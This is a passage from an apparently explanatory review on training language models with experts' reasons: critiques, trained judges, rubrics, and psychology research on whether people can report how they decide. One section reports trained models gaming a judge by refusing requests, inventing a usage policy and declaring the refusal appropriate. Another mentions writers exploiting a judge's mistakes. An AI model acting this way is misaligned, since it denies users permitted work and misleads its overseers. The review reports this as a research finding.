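Here $c_k$ is 1 if the rater ticked reason $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the model's probability for that tick. Suppose the rater ticked only "safe clearance", and the model gave that reason a probability of 0.7 and the other two 0.4 and 0.2. The penalties sum to 0.36 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 1.09, and multiplying by 0.2 gives the 0.22 that is added to the total.

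The regulariser penalises large scores and abrupt changes in score from one moment of a clip to the next, without using raters' reasons. Nayak and colleagues included it because a preference constrains only the clips' total scores, and many different moment-by-moment scores give the same totals.

They collected 350 comparisons and used 90% of them for training. They then trained the robot on its ordinary task reward plus the learned score, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators compared the resulting paths without knowing which training had produced each one.

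| Weight | Reward model trained on | Clearance from obstacles | Reached goal safely (%) | Annotators' approval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preferences only | 1.82 | 66.7 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | Preferences and reasons | 1.90 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| 0.1 | Preferences and regulariser | 1.80 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.1 | All three | 1.99 | 78.3 | 67.2 |
| 0.2 | Preferences only | 1.78 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
| 0.2 | Preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
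| 0.2 | Preferences and regulariser | 2.05 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| 0.2 | All three | 2.18 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

*Results from Nayak and colleagues. Approval is the rate at which annotators preferred the paths.*

Including reasons roughly doubled the approval rate at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one. But the regulariser alone did as well or better, and adding reasons to it did not raise approval further. The ticks may therefore have helped mainly by keeping a small network from overfitting a few hundred choices. A version with ticks shuffled between clips would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

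The paths did keep furthest from obstacles when training used all three terms, which is consistent with the robot having learned from the "safe clearance" ticks. At the lower weight, the differences in clearance were small compared with the variation in the results. At the higher weight, clearance rose clearly, from 1.78 with preferences only to 2.18 with all three terms, but the regulariser without reasons had already raised it to 2.05. The network also received the distance to obstacles as an input, so the tick could only emphasise information it already had. The method doesn't require the score to depend on the stated reason either. The network predicts ticks and scores from a shared layer, so it could learn to predict "safe clearance" accurately and still score clips on something else.

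### Learning from a written critique

A rater can convey much more with a critique than with a tick, for example "you assumed that Anna was lying, but her statement is consistent with the others". One way to train on a critique is to have the model use it to revise its answer, then treat the revision as a better answer to the original question. At test time, the model has to produce such an answer without seeing a critique.

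Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Suppose 25% of a model's first attempts at a puzzle are right. A correct revision then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the correct revision more likely as a first answer and the wrong one less likely. Comparing revisions with first attempts matters because, if the critique makes every revision correct, the model would learn nothing from comparing revisions with each other.

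Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique itself. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. The main comparison was with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only a numerical reward for each answer.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Revised answers | Predicted critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
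| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, scored from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

*First-attempt results without a critique, from Song and colleagues. The maths models trained on a set of problems called DAPO.*

The gains were large on puzzles and modest on maths. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to earn one reward, so it learns little from rewards, whereas a critique can be useful after every failure. In a further test on the liar puzzles and maths, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. The revision method then did worse, so the model must have learned something from the critiques beyond the verdict.

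A program checked the puzzle answers and a separate critic model explained the mistakes, so the experiment did not compare an expert's reasons with her own labels. The critic was also far larger than the learner, so some of the gain may have come from the critic's skill at solving the problems.

Another way to use a critique is to run two copies of the model on the same answer, with only one given the critique. Suppose the model writes a program that reads one item past the end of a list, and the critique is the resulting error message. Where the program sets the loop's length, the copy with the critique should give the correct length a higher probability than the other copy does. Training moves the probabilities of the copy without the critique towards those of the copy with it, token by token.

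Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, also trained the informed copy to make better use of critiques. On programming problems, where the critiques were test errors, Qwen3-8B solved 49.6%, compared with 45.6% after training on rewards alone. On science questions, where the model critiqued its own failed answers, it reached 78.1%, compared with 73.1% with rewards alone. But rewards alone worked best for maths and for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that such models cannot understand critiques, and that an imprecise critique can reinforce mistakes in maths. No person wrote any of the critiques, so these results show what detailed feedback can do in general, but don't show whether a rater's reasons would have the same effect.

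### Teaching a judge to reason like the expert

An expert cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so developers often use a *judge*, a language model that grades answers in the expert's place. They can use critiques to train the judge.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks that have no answer key. The learners were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned experiments in AI alignment research. Larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, stood in for the expert and wrote a detailed assessment of each story or plan before scoring it. Each learner also had a judge built from the same model.

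A model trained against an imperfect judge eventually learns to produce work that the judge scores highly but the expert dislikes. Ye and Benton therefore trained the writer for a while, collected new assessments from the expert, updated the judge and continued training. They compared the results with those of training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scores and raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100.

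For stories, an untrained judge recovered 8% of that improvement. Adding a rubric based on the expert's assessments to the judge's instructions raised this to at most 35%. Training the judge to reproduce the full assessments recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer samples than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer samples. For research plans, trained judges recovered the full improvement with 10 times fewer samples, but judges given rubrics did no better than an untrained judge without one.

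Ye and Benton also trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as their largest full-assessment version. The writer was exploiting this judge's mistakes within 200 training steps of every update. A judge trained on the written feedback without the scores worked as well as one trained on both. In this experiment, the scores added little to the written feedback and could not replace it.

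The comparison matches the number of samples but not the time needed to produce them, and a person can give a score much faster than they can write a page of feedback. However, the smallest full-assessment version used only 15% as many samples as the scores-only judge and still recovered about 80% of the improvement. A written assessment could therefore take several times as long as a score and still be worthwhile, if human assessments are as useful as those from Opus. They may not be, because Opus writes its reasons before its score, whereas a human rater often decides first. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

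Another difference was that the scores-only judge returned a number directly, while the other judges wrote out their reasoning first. Perhaps any reasoning would have helped, whether or not it resembled the expert's.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, separated these explanations. Their expert was also a language model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9. Some smaller judges learned to predict only the scores. Others first learned to imitate the expert's reasoning and then practised predicting its scores.

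Scores-only judges and reasoning judges agreed with the expert to a similar degree on ordinary replies, but their effects differed when Liu and colleagues used them to train other language models. Models trained against scores-only judges received rising scores from those judges but falling scores from the expert. Models trained against reasoning judges received very high scores from both the judges and the expert. Judges that reasoned without having been given the expert's reasoning did not produce this result, and neither did scores-only judges given rubrics written by the expert. This is good evidence that the expert's reasoning contained information missing from its scores and rubrics.

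However, the trained models got their high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. This worked on gpt-oss-120b even though its instructions included a rule against such manipulation. The judges had learned the expert's weaknesses along with its standards. A judge trained on radiologist B's notes might similarly reward any report that mentions a suspicious rib shadow.

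### Rubrics and the reasons behind a grade

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge applies to each answer. It turns reasons into rules that people can read and edit. Developers can derive a rubric from an expert's work, verdicts or explanations.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used only experts' work. Li, Jin and colleagues removed a section from a published computer science paper, asked a language model to write a replacement of similar length, and asked a judge which version was better. Standard judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models involved, and judges with an ordinary rubric preferred it in every comparison.

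The researchers assumed that the published, human-written section was better. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for generating rubrics, to raise the scores of human-written sections and lower those of machine-written ones. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for machine-written ones. The original rubrics were checklists of a paper's claims, which rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. The new rubrics rewarded selecting what mattered and keeping to the section's purpose.

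One result suggests that this procedure learned more than superficial signs of human authorship, which would have been easy to learn. Human sections scored 1.39 points higher than those from GPT-5.6 for high-quality papers, but only 0.37 higher for low-quality ones. Li, Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics and compared its writing blind with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model's version in 16 of 18 comparisons on their own papers and in 19 of 20 on stories.

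These comparisons were few, and the researchers were judging their own method. More importantly, the experts gave no explanations. Each training example is in effect a preference pair in which the expert's text always wins, so the study shows that readable criteria can be recovered from such pairs, but not whether asking the experts for their criteria would have worked better.

When a language model judge gives its own reasons, a person can check them. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed 1,131 critiques in which language models had flagged a mistake by an AI agent doing customer service or data analysis. The reviewers marked each critique as right, as finding a real mistake but explaining it badly, or as a false alarm.

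The reviewers marked 555 critiques as right, 289 as badly explained and 287 as false alarms. So when a judge had found a real mistake, its explanation was wrong or inadequate about a third of the time (289 of 844). A developer who compared only the judges' verdicts with the reviewers' would have missed all 289 bad explanations.

The researchers also tried to improve an agent's performance by giving 20 of the rated critiques as examples, either to the agent or to a judge that could ask it to try again. The only statistically significant gain was small, and it came from giving the judge 20 critiques that reviewers had marked as right. The reviewers' ratings are themselves verdict labels on a model's reasons. The experiment did not use the reviewers' own explanations, so it cannot show whether those would have added anything.

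*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing people's own reasons against their labels. Netflix generates short texts that explain why it recommends a film or series, and LLM judges screen them. Human raters marked about 900 of these texts as pass or fail and wrote a reason for every failure. The raters followed guidelines from Netflix's writing experts, which also served as the judges' first rubrics.

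For each of three criteria, a language model repeatedly revised the rubric after seeing the judge's mistakes. In the label-only version, a mistake was a text on which the judge and the rater gave different verdicts. The version with reasons also counted texts that both had failed for different reasons. For example, a rater might fail a text for naming the wrong genre, while the judge fails it for being vague. Their labels match, but the judge has missed the genre error. This matters because Netflix sends the judge's reason to the model that rewrites the text.

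Kong and colleagues used another language model to check whether two reasons matched, and its results agreed with those of trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. The team repeated the experiment eight times with different splits of the data.

| Criterion | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught more bad texts than the original rubric | Caught more still, but rejected more good texts |
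| 2 | Little change, because the original rubric was nearly perfect | Little change |
| 3 | Every revision made the judge worse, so the original rubric stayed | Caught more bad texts and passed slightly more good ones |

*Results on texts held back for testing, from Kong and colleagues.*

Raters' reasons therefore helped clearly on one criterion, helped on another but with a drawback, and made no difference on the third. Unlike the experiments with Opus and gpt-oss-120b, this one used reasons that people had written. But the raters were applying someone else's guidelines, so they may mostly have been naming the rule a text broke, which is easier to put into words than a radiologist's impression of an X-ray.

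Some of the benefit may also have come from seeing more cases, since the label-only version left out some texts that the version with reasons included. A fairer control would include those texts without the raters' reasons, or with reasons given for other texts.

Kong and colleagues advise developers that a modest set of examples with reasons is more useful than a large set with labels alone. Their experiment does not test this, because the version with reasons and the label-only version used the same 900 texts. A comparison that matched rater time would give the label-only version the extra texts that raters could have marked instead of writing reasons.

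## Whether experts can report how they decided

People who explain a verdict are usually sincere, but they can still be wrong about what led them to it. This possibility is the basis of a short argument against relying on rationales:

1. A rationale passes on an expert's judgement only if it reports what produced her verdict.
2. People often cannot tell what produced their verdicts, and they give other reasons instead.
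3. Therefore, rationales often fail to pass on an expert's judgement.

Psychologists have disputed the second premise since the 1970s. The first is also open to question, because a reason can teach a learner something useful even if it did not influence the expert.

### Causes that people fail to mention

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. The pairs were identical. Shoppers picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned its position. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually all the shoppers denied it.

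In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the related answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what, not by observing their own thinking. They tested this with a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted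 much the same effect.

On this account, a report can still be correct, and it tends to be when the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing people expect to matter. Radiologist A has better theories about X-rays than a shopper has about stockings, so "rounded spot behind the heart" may well be the true cause of A's verdict. But another radiologist who saw only the film and the verdict could perhaps have given the same reason. A developer can check this by asking a second radiologist to guess A's reasons. If the guesses predict A's later verdicts as well as A's own reasons do, the developer could have got the same information from the second radiologist.

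The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The hidden influence may also have been only one of several causes, so a student who credited their mother's detergent could have been partly right. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the evidence does not hold up once we allow for people responding to what they think the experimenter expects. It also objects to the comparison with outside observers, because a participant who remembers the cause and an observer who guesses well can give the same answer.

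### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

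Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% if we include cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed something. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often they noticed. Their explanations for swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, while others clearly described the face the participant had picked.

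*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports similar results for jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

These experiments involved personal tastes, whereas raters of chatbot replies judge someone else's text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, therefore tried the swap on 50 crowd workers, who each compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed workers the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

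In one case, the rater had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised this as "specific and accurate information".

| What the rater's justification referred to | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| Something in the reply the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
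| Something in the reply the rater had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

*Justifications for 200 swapped replies, from Wu.*

Raters therefore failed to report 91% of the swaps, but they clearly justified the rejected reply in only 21% of cases. In the 111 undetected cases where the justification was specific enough to trace, 62% of the justifications matched the reply the rater had originally chosen. Many raters seem to have written from memory without looking closely at the text in front of them. Their reasons kept some connection to the original choice, which counts against the strongest version of the second premise. Vague justifications are a separate problem, because a comment like "Good response. I like it" teaches a learner nothing, whether or not it is true.

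Wu's raters may also have had little preference between the options. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An expert with a firm opinion might notice a swap more often, but Wu did not test experts. Language models sorted the justifications into categories, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The 91% figure also doesn't measure how often raters' labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap. The experiments show that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, and that such reasons can look just like real ones, so a developer cannot identify confabulated rationales by looking for hesitation or lack of detail.

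Using language models as raters does not reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but their earlier answers and reasoning were still in context. When the earlier answer contained only the choice, the rate for one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

### Three levels of verbal report

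Ericsson and Simon accept that people often explain themselves badly, but they attribute this to how researchers question them. They distinguish three levels of verbal report by how much work the speaker must do before speaking.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Expected effect on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices words or numbers already in mind | "Carry the 3", while multiplying 17 by 45 | None |
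| 2 | Puts images or other wordless content into words | "Something round behind the heart" | Slower, but with the same steps |
| 3 | Selects, explains or infers | "I'm referring this because the edge is ragged" | The steps may change |

The prediction follows from the limits of short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items at once. At the first two levels, people report items that the task has already put in short-term memory. At the third, they have to find or create information they would not otherwise have attended to, which can affect what they do next.

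Ericsson and Simon cite experiments that support the distinction. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, though thinking aloud took about 50% longer. In another, people had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They solved it in fewer moves and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards, apparently because having to explain each move made them plan.

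Reports of current thoughts also match behaviour closely in simple tasks. In one experiment, people stated a rule before sorting each card, and their sorting matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon make three objections to the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Many of the questions, such as why someone had accepted more electric shock than average, could be answered without remembering anything. Some were about thoughts the person had never had, such as how they would have reacted to a different version of a story. And researchers often asked after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what intermediate results they have reached.

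This reply defends thinking aloud well, but it gives little support to most rationales. A rater who explains in a comment box why one response was better is giving a level 3 report, usually after the decision. Ericsson and Simon would expect such a report to be unreliable too.

Their theory also explains why an expert's think-aloud trace has gaps. With practice, people perform a task's intermediate steps without holding them in short-term memory, so they cannot report them. Recognising something familiar can take less than a tenth of a second and leaves no steps to report. Practice may therefore improve A's theories about X-rays while making it harder to observe how A reads one. Cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer helps experts reconstruct missing steps, is meant to fill some of these gaps.

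### Whether talking changes the judgement

If thinking aloud changed how experts judge, the trace would describe a different process from the one a developer wants to capture. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined the results of 94 studies. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, this meta-analysis found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Ericsson also proposed the theory, so independent tests are valuable.

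Wurgaft and colleagues also had 60 people play the Game of 24 without being told to speak. These players solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for people thinking aloud, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People thinking aloud took longer, at 125 seconds per problem compared with 118, but both groups found the same problems hard. Success rates across problems correlated at 0.79 between the two groups, close to the 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. Talking therefore seems to have slowed people down without changing how they solved the problems.

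People can explain their arithmetic more easily than they can describe a face, since much of arithmetic is already in words and numbers. In studies of *verbal overshadowing*, which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler introduced in 1990, people who had described a face in detail were worse at picking it out of a line-up. Later replications confirmed the effect, but its size depended heavily on when people gave the description.

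Giving reasons can also make a preference worse. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained tasters than the other students' ratings did. One explanation is that people who have to give reasons look for the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one.

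Ericsson (2002) uses the three-level theory to interpret verbal overshadowing. Describing a face on request differs from voicing a passing thought, so the effect is not evidence against ordinary thinking aloud. But it matters to anyone who asks experts for rationales. A radiologist who must describe a shadow before deciding could give too much weight to features that have names, such as "ragged", and too little to an overall impression.

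Describing and explaining can also help. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people who described a scene became much better at recognising it later, and giving reasons helped with the Tower of Hanoi. Giving reasons may help most when a task rewards planning and do the most harm when it depends on impressions that are hard to put into words.

A developer can reduce the risk by recording the expert's verdict before asking for her reason and not letting her change the verdict afterwards. But if she knows the question is coming, she might already be choosing the verdict she can best defend. Comparing her verdicts in sessions with and without the question would show whether it affects them.

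### Guided recall of a choice

Better questions might also improve reports given after a decision. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with swapped photographs on 30 students. Each student explained two of the three swapped choices in the usual way. For the third, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer helped the student relive the choice in detail. The interviewer asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?", and never asked "why".

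The students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) when they were interviewed before turning the photograph over, and 16 of 48 (33%) when they were not. These counts include swaps they recognised only later. Their ordinary explanations were mostly about the face, such as a smile or delicate features. After the interview questions, they also described what they had done, such as imagining how the woman would react to a greeting.

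Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes if someone guides them. But the experiment measured whether students knew which face they had picked, not whether they knew why, and a person could remember a face and still be wrong about what made it attractive. The interviewer repeatedly asked the students to picture the faces again, and this alone could have strengthened their memory of the photograph. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. The researchers checked that the questions did not suggest any features of the faces, but the interviewer could have influenced the students in other ways.

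A fairer test would give another group the same amount of practice recalling the photographs, without asking them how they chose. It would then check whether the reported reasons predict people's choices between new faces.

Time is another limitation. The students took about three seconds to choose a face, while the interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes. An expert could produce hundreds of verdicts in the time one interview takes, so a developer would probably reserve such interviews for a few instructive cases.

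### What spoken thoughts add to a record of choices

Even an incomplete trace can reveal something that answers do not. In the Game of 24 study, 29 problems could be solved only with division, and people solved 20% of these, compared with 59% of the others. In the recordings, 47% of the people who failed such a problem never mentioned trying division, which suggests an explanation that wrong answers alone could not provide. Some may have considered it silently, but a teacher who heard the recordings would know to suggest division before correcting anyone's arithmetic.

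A language model coded the study's 4,947 usable recordings in under two hours for $74. People would have needed about 816 hours, based on the speed of the two researchers who coded a sample. However, 1,240 of the original 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the software reminded quiet participants to speak. A developer who pays experts to think aloud will probably lose some recordings too.

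*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help to recover a person's judgement policy. The researchers had 72 people think aloud before each of 19 choices between two risky options. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, then wrote small programs to predict each person's choices. In one condition it saw only the person's earlier choices, and in the other it also saw what they had said. The researchers scored the programs on 10 choices the model had not seen.

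Programs based on both choices and speech fitted these 10 choices better on average, and the difference was statistically significant. However, they fitted better for only about 60% of the participants.

Xie and colleagues also sorted the programs into three main types. An *integrated utility* program combines the gains, losses and probabilities of each option into a value before comparing them. An *explicit comparator* calculates the difference between the two options' values directly. A *rule-based operator* applies if-then rules. For 69.4% of participants, the best program with speech was of a different type from the best program without it. The researchers conclude that speech can reveal mechanisms they could not recover from choices alone.

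This conclusion depends on how often repeated runs on identical data disagree, which the paper does not report. A language model can write a different program each time it runs, even when the data are the same. If the three types were equally common and each run arrived at one of them at random, two runs would disagree 67% of the time, which is close to 69.4%. The types may not have been equally common, and the real rate could be much lower, but without knowing it we cannot tell how many of the changes came from the speech.

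The researchers already ran the procedure ten times per person in each condition and kept only the best program. They could split each person's ten choices-only runs into two sets of five and count how often the best programs from the two sets differ in type. They could also add a swapped-trace control by giving the language model another participant's speech.

Even a reliable change from one type of program to the other might reflect how the program is written more than how the person decides. If predictions depend only on the difference between two values, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a program that calculates this difference can make exactly the same predictions as one that calculates the two values separately.

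The improved fit is the stronger result, but it may be somewhat inflated because the same 10 choices were used both to select the best of the ten programs and to measure how well it fit. Measuring the final fit on a separate set of choices would avoid this.

A study of chemistry students gives a reason not to replace recorded think-aloud traces with ones written by a language model, even to save money. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's attempts with 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems. The model's versions were longer, more coherent and less varied. Where a student said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. Giving the model more information about the student's situation widened the gap in coherence. The students were mostly novices, so the comparison might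 differ for experts.

### Causes and justifications

According to an anecdote, Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English chief justice, advised an inexperienced judge to announce his decisions without giving reasons, because the decisions would probably be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong. In this story, Mansfield assumes that a person can judge well without being able to explain how.

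"Reason" can mean a *cause*, which is whatever produced the verdict, or a *justification*, which is a consideration that supports the verdict whether or not it influenced the expert. The two need different tests. A researcher could test whether a ragged edge caused A to write "refer" by smoothing the edge on a copy of the film and seeing whether A's verdict changes. The researcher could test whether a ragged edge justifies the verdict by checking biopsy results to see whether spots with ragged edges are more often cancerous.

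| | Supports the verdict | Does not support the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Produced the verdict** | Teaches the expert's policy and something true about the cases | Reveals a mistake, such as B's reliance on rib shadows |
| **Did not produce the verdict** | Teaches something true, but not the expert's policy | Misleads the learner about both |

The first premise of the argument against rationales is therefore true only if "passing on an expert's judgement" means reproducing her policy. Theoretical results showing that traces can make learning much more efficient also assume that the same process produced the trace and the verdict. If the aim is a learner who reaches correct verdicts, a confabulated reason may still help. In the experiment on Chinese texts, reasons written for labels that were already known helped a small model.

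Sometimes a developer does not want to pass on the true cause of a judgement. Many of the shoppers could have accurately explained their choice by saying "It was on the right", but the position of the stockings had nothing to do with their quality. If a rater prefers a chatbot's reply because it appeared first on the screen, a model that learns the real cause will learn a bias. A reason the rater made up afterwards, such as "it answers the question", could be a better guide to good replies.

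A confabulated reason is worth learning from if it is true of the case, helps predict the right answer in other cases and gives the learner new information. A developer can check all three without knowing how the expert reached her verdict, as long as there is an independent standard such as a biopsy. Preferences between chatbot replies usually have no such standard, so the developer can only check whether the reason predicts the rater's verdicts on new replies.

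Such a reason stops being useful where the expert's judgement is better than her explanation. Suppose A recognises nodules by an overall impression but always explains the verdict by pointing to a ragged edge. A trainee who learns to look for ragged edges will get many films right, but will write "normal" on a film with a smooth-edged nodule that A would refer.

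## Cognitive task analysis and the steps experts leave out

An expert can describe her work accurately and still omit most of what a learner needs. A surgeon might describe every cut correctly and never mention how she decides where to make the first one. *Cognitive task analysis*, a family of structured interviews and observations, aims to recover these missing steps. According to *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, ordinary task analysis often just lists what people do, while cognitive task analysis concentrates on reasoning and decisions that nobody can observe directly.

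### How practice hides a step

A learner driver changing gear thinks "clutch down, lever across, clutch up" and has to hold each step in mind. After a few thousand gear changes, the sound of the engine sets off the whole movement, and the driver can talk to a passenger while doing it. As Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts, the driver can no longer report the separate steps. When asked how to change gear, the driver has to work the steps out again, perhaps by moving a hand in the air, or repeat what an instructor once said.

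Decisions become automatic in the same way. A young surgeon may ask herself whether a patient's neck is too swollen to feel the usual landmarks. Years later, when she feels a swollen neck, she makes a different cut without noticing that she made a decision.

If an expert leaves out a step only because it seems too obvious to mention, an interviewer who notices the gap can recover it by asking. A step she performs automatically is harder to recover because she has to reconstruct it, usually from a particular case or by watching what she does.

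### Counting what surgeons leave out

The educational psychologist Richard Clark and his colleagues measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed three other surgeons to compile a full list of 46 steps, then compared it with transcripts of the teaching.

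| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

By these figures, the average lesson left out about 60% of the steps. The experts explained how to carry out only 13% of the 27 actions.

The researchers then interviewed the same three experts. Speaking freely, the experts described 44% of the steps on average (20 of 46). The interviewer's prompts raised this to 66% (31 of 46), so 15 steps were still missing.

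With three experts and five decision steps, the 73% probably represents 11 omissions out of a possible 15. Some omissions may not be real gaps. The researchers compared only what the experts said, so an action that a surgeon demonstrated silently would apparently count as omitted, which may have inflated the figure for actions more than for decisions. A surgeon with a different but equally good technique would also appear to omit steps. On the other hand, the list could not include any step that all three of the other surgeons had forgotten they perform. No group of experts went over the procedure again without prompts, so some of the rise from 44% to 66% might have come from having more time to think.

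If a well-prompted expert still omits a third of the steps, it makes sense to interview several experts. Three who each missed a random 34% would together miss only about 4%. The real figure is likely to be higher, because surgeons often perform the same steps automatically and so omit the same ones.

### The bottleneck in expert systems

AI developers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they built *expert systems*, programs that applied hand-written rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules such as "IF the child has a fever AND the pulse is fast, THEN consider sepsis". The program could not fill gaps in these rules with common sense, as a human trainee sometimes can.

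Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) notes that the finished expert systems were also brittle and expensive to maintain, and they needed experts' continued involvement. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how knowledge engineers of the period turned to structured interviews, thinking aloud and the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989. Klein is also known for the theory of recognition-primed decision, in which experienced people recognise a workable action without comparing options.

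### One incident, step by step

The critical decision method replaces general questions about a job with detailed questions about one real event. In a made-up case, a three-year-old boy arrives at hospital with a high fever and a fast pulse. A nurse gives him paracetamol, his temperature falls, and a junior doctor decides the boy has a virus and can go home. A paediatrician passing the bed stops the discharge and orders antibiotics. Tests later show the boy had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

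If asked in a plain interview how she recognises sepsis, the paediatrician would probably mention fever, a fast pulse and a child who "looks unwell". All of this is true, but the junior doctor already knew it, and "looks unwell" names the skill the junior doctor lacked without explaining it. The critical decision method would go as follows.

1. **Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which the paediatrician's own judgement changed what happened and a less experienced doctor might have acted differently. A routine case would be a poor choice, since she would have handled it automatically and might confuse it with dozens of others.
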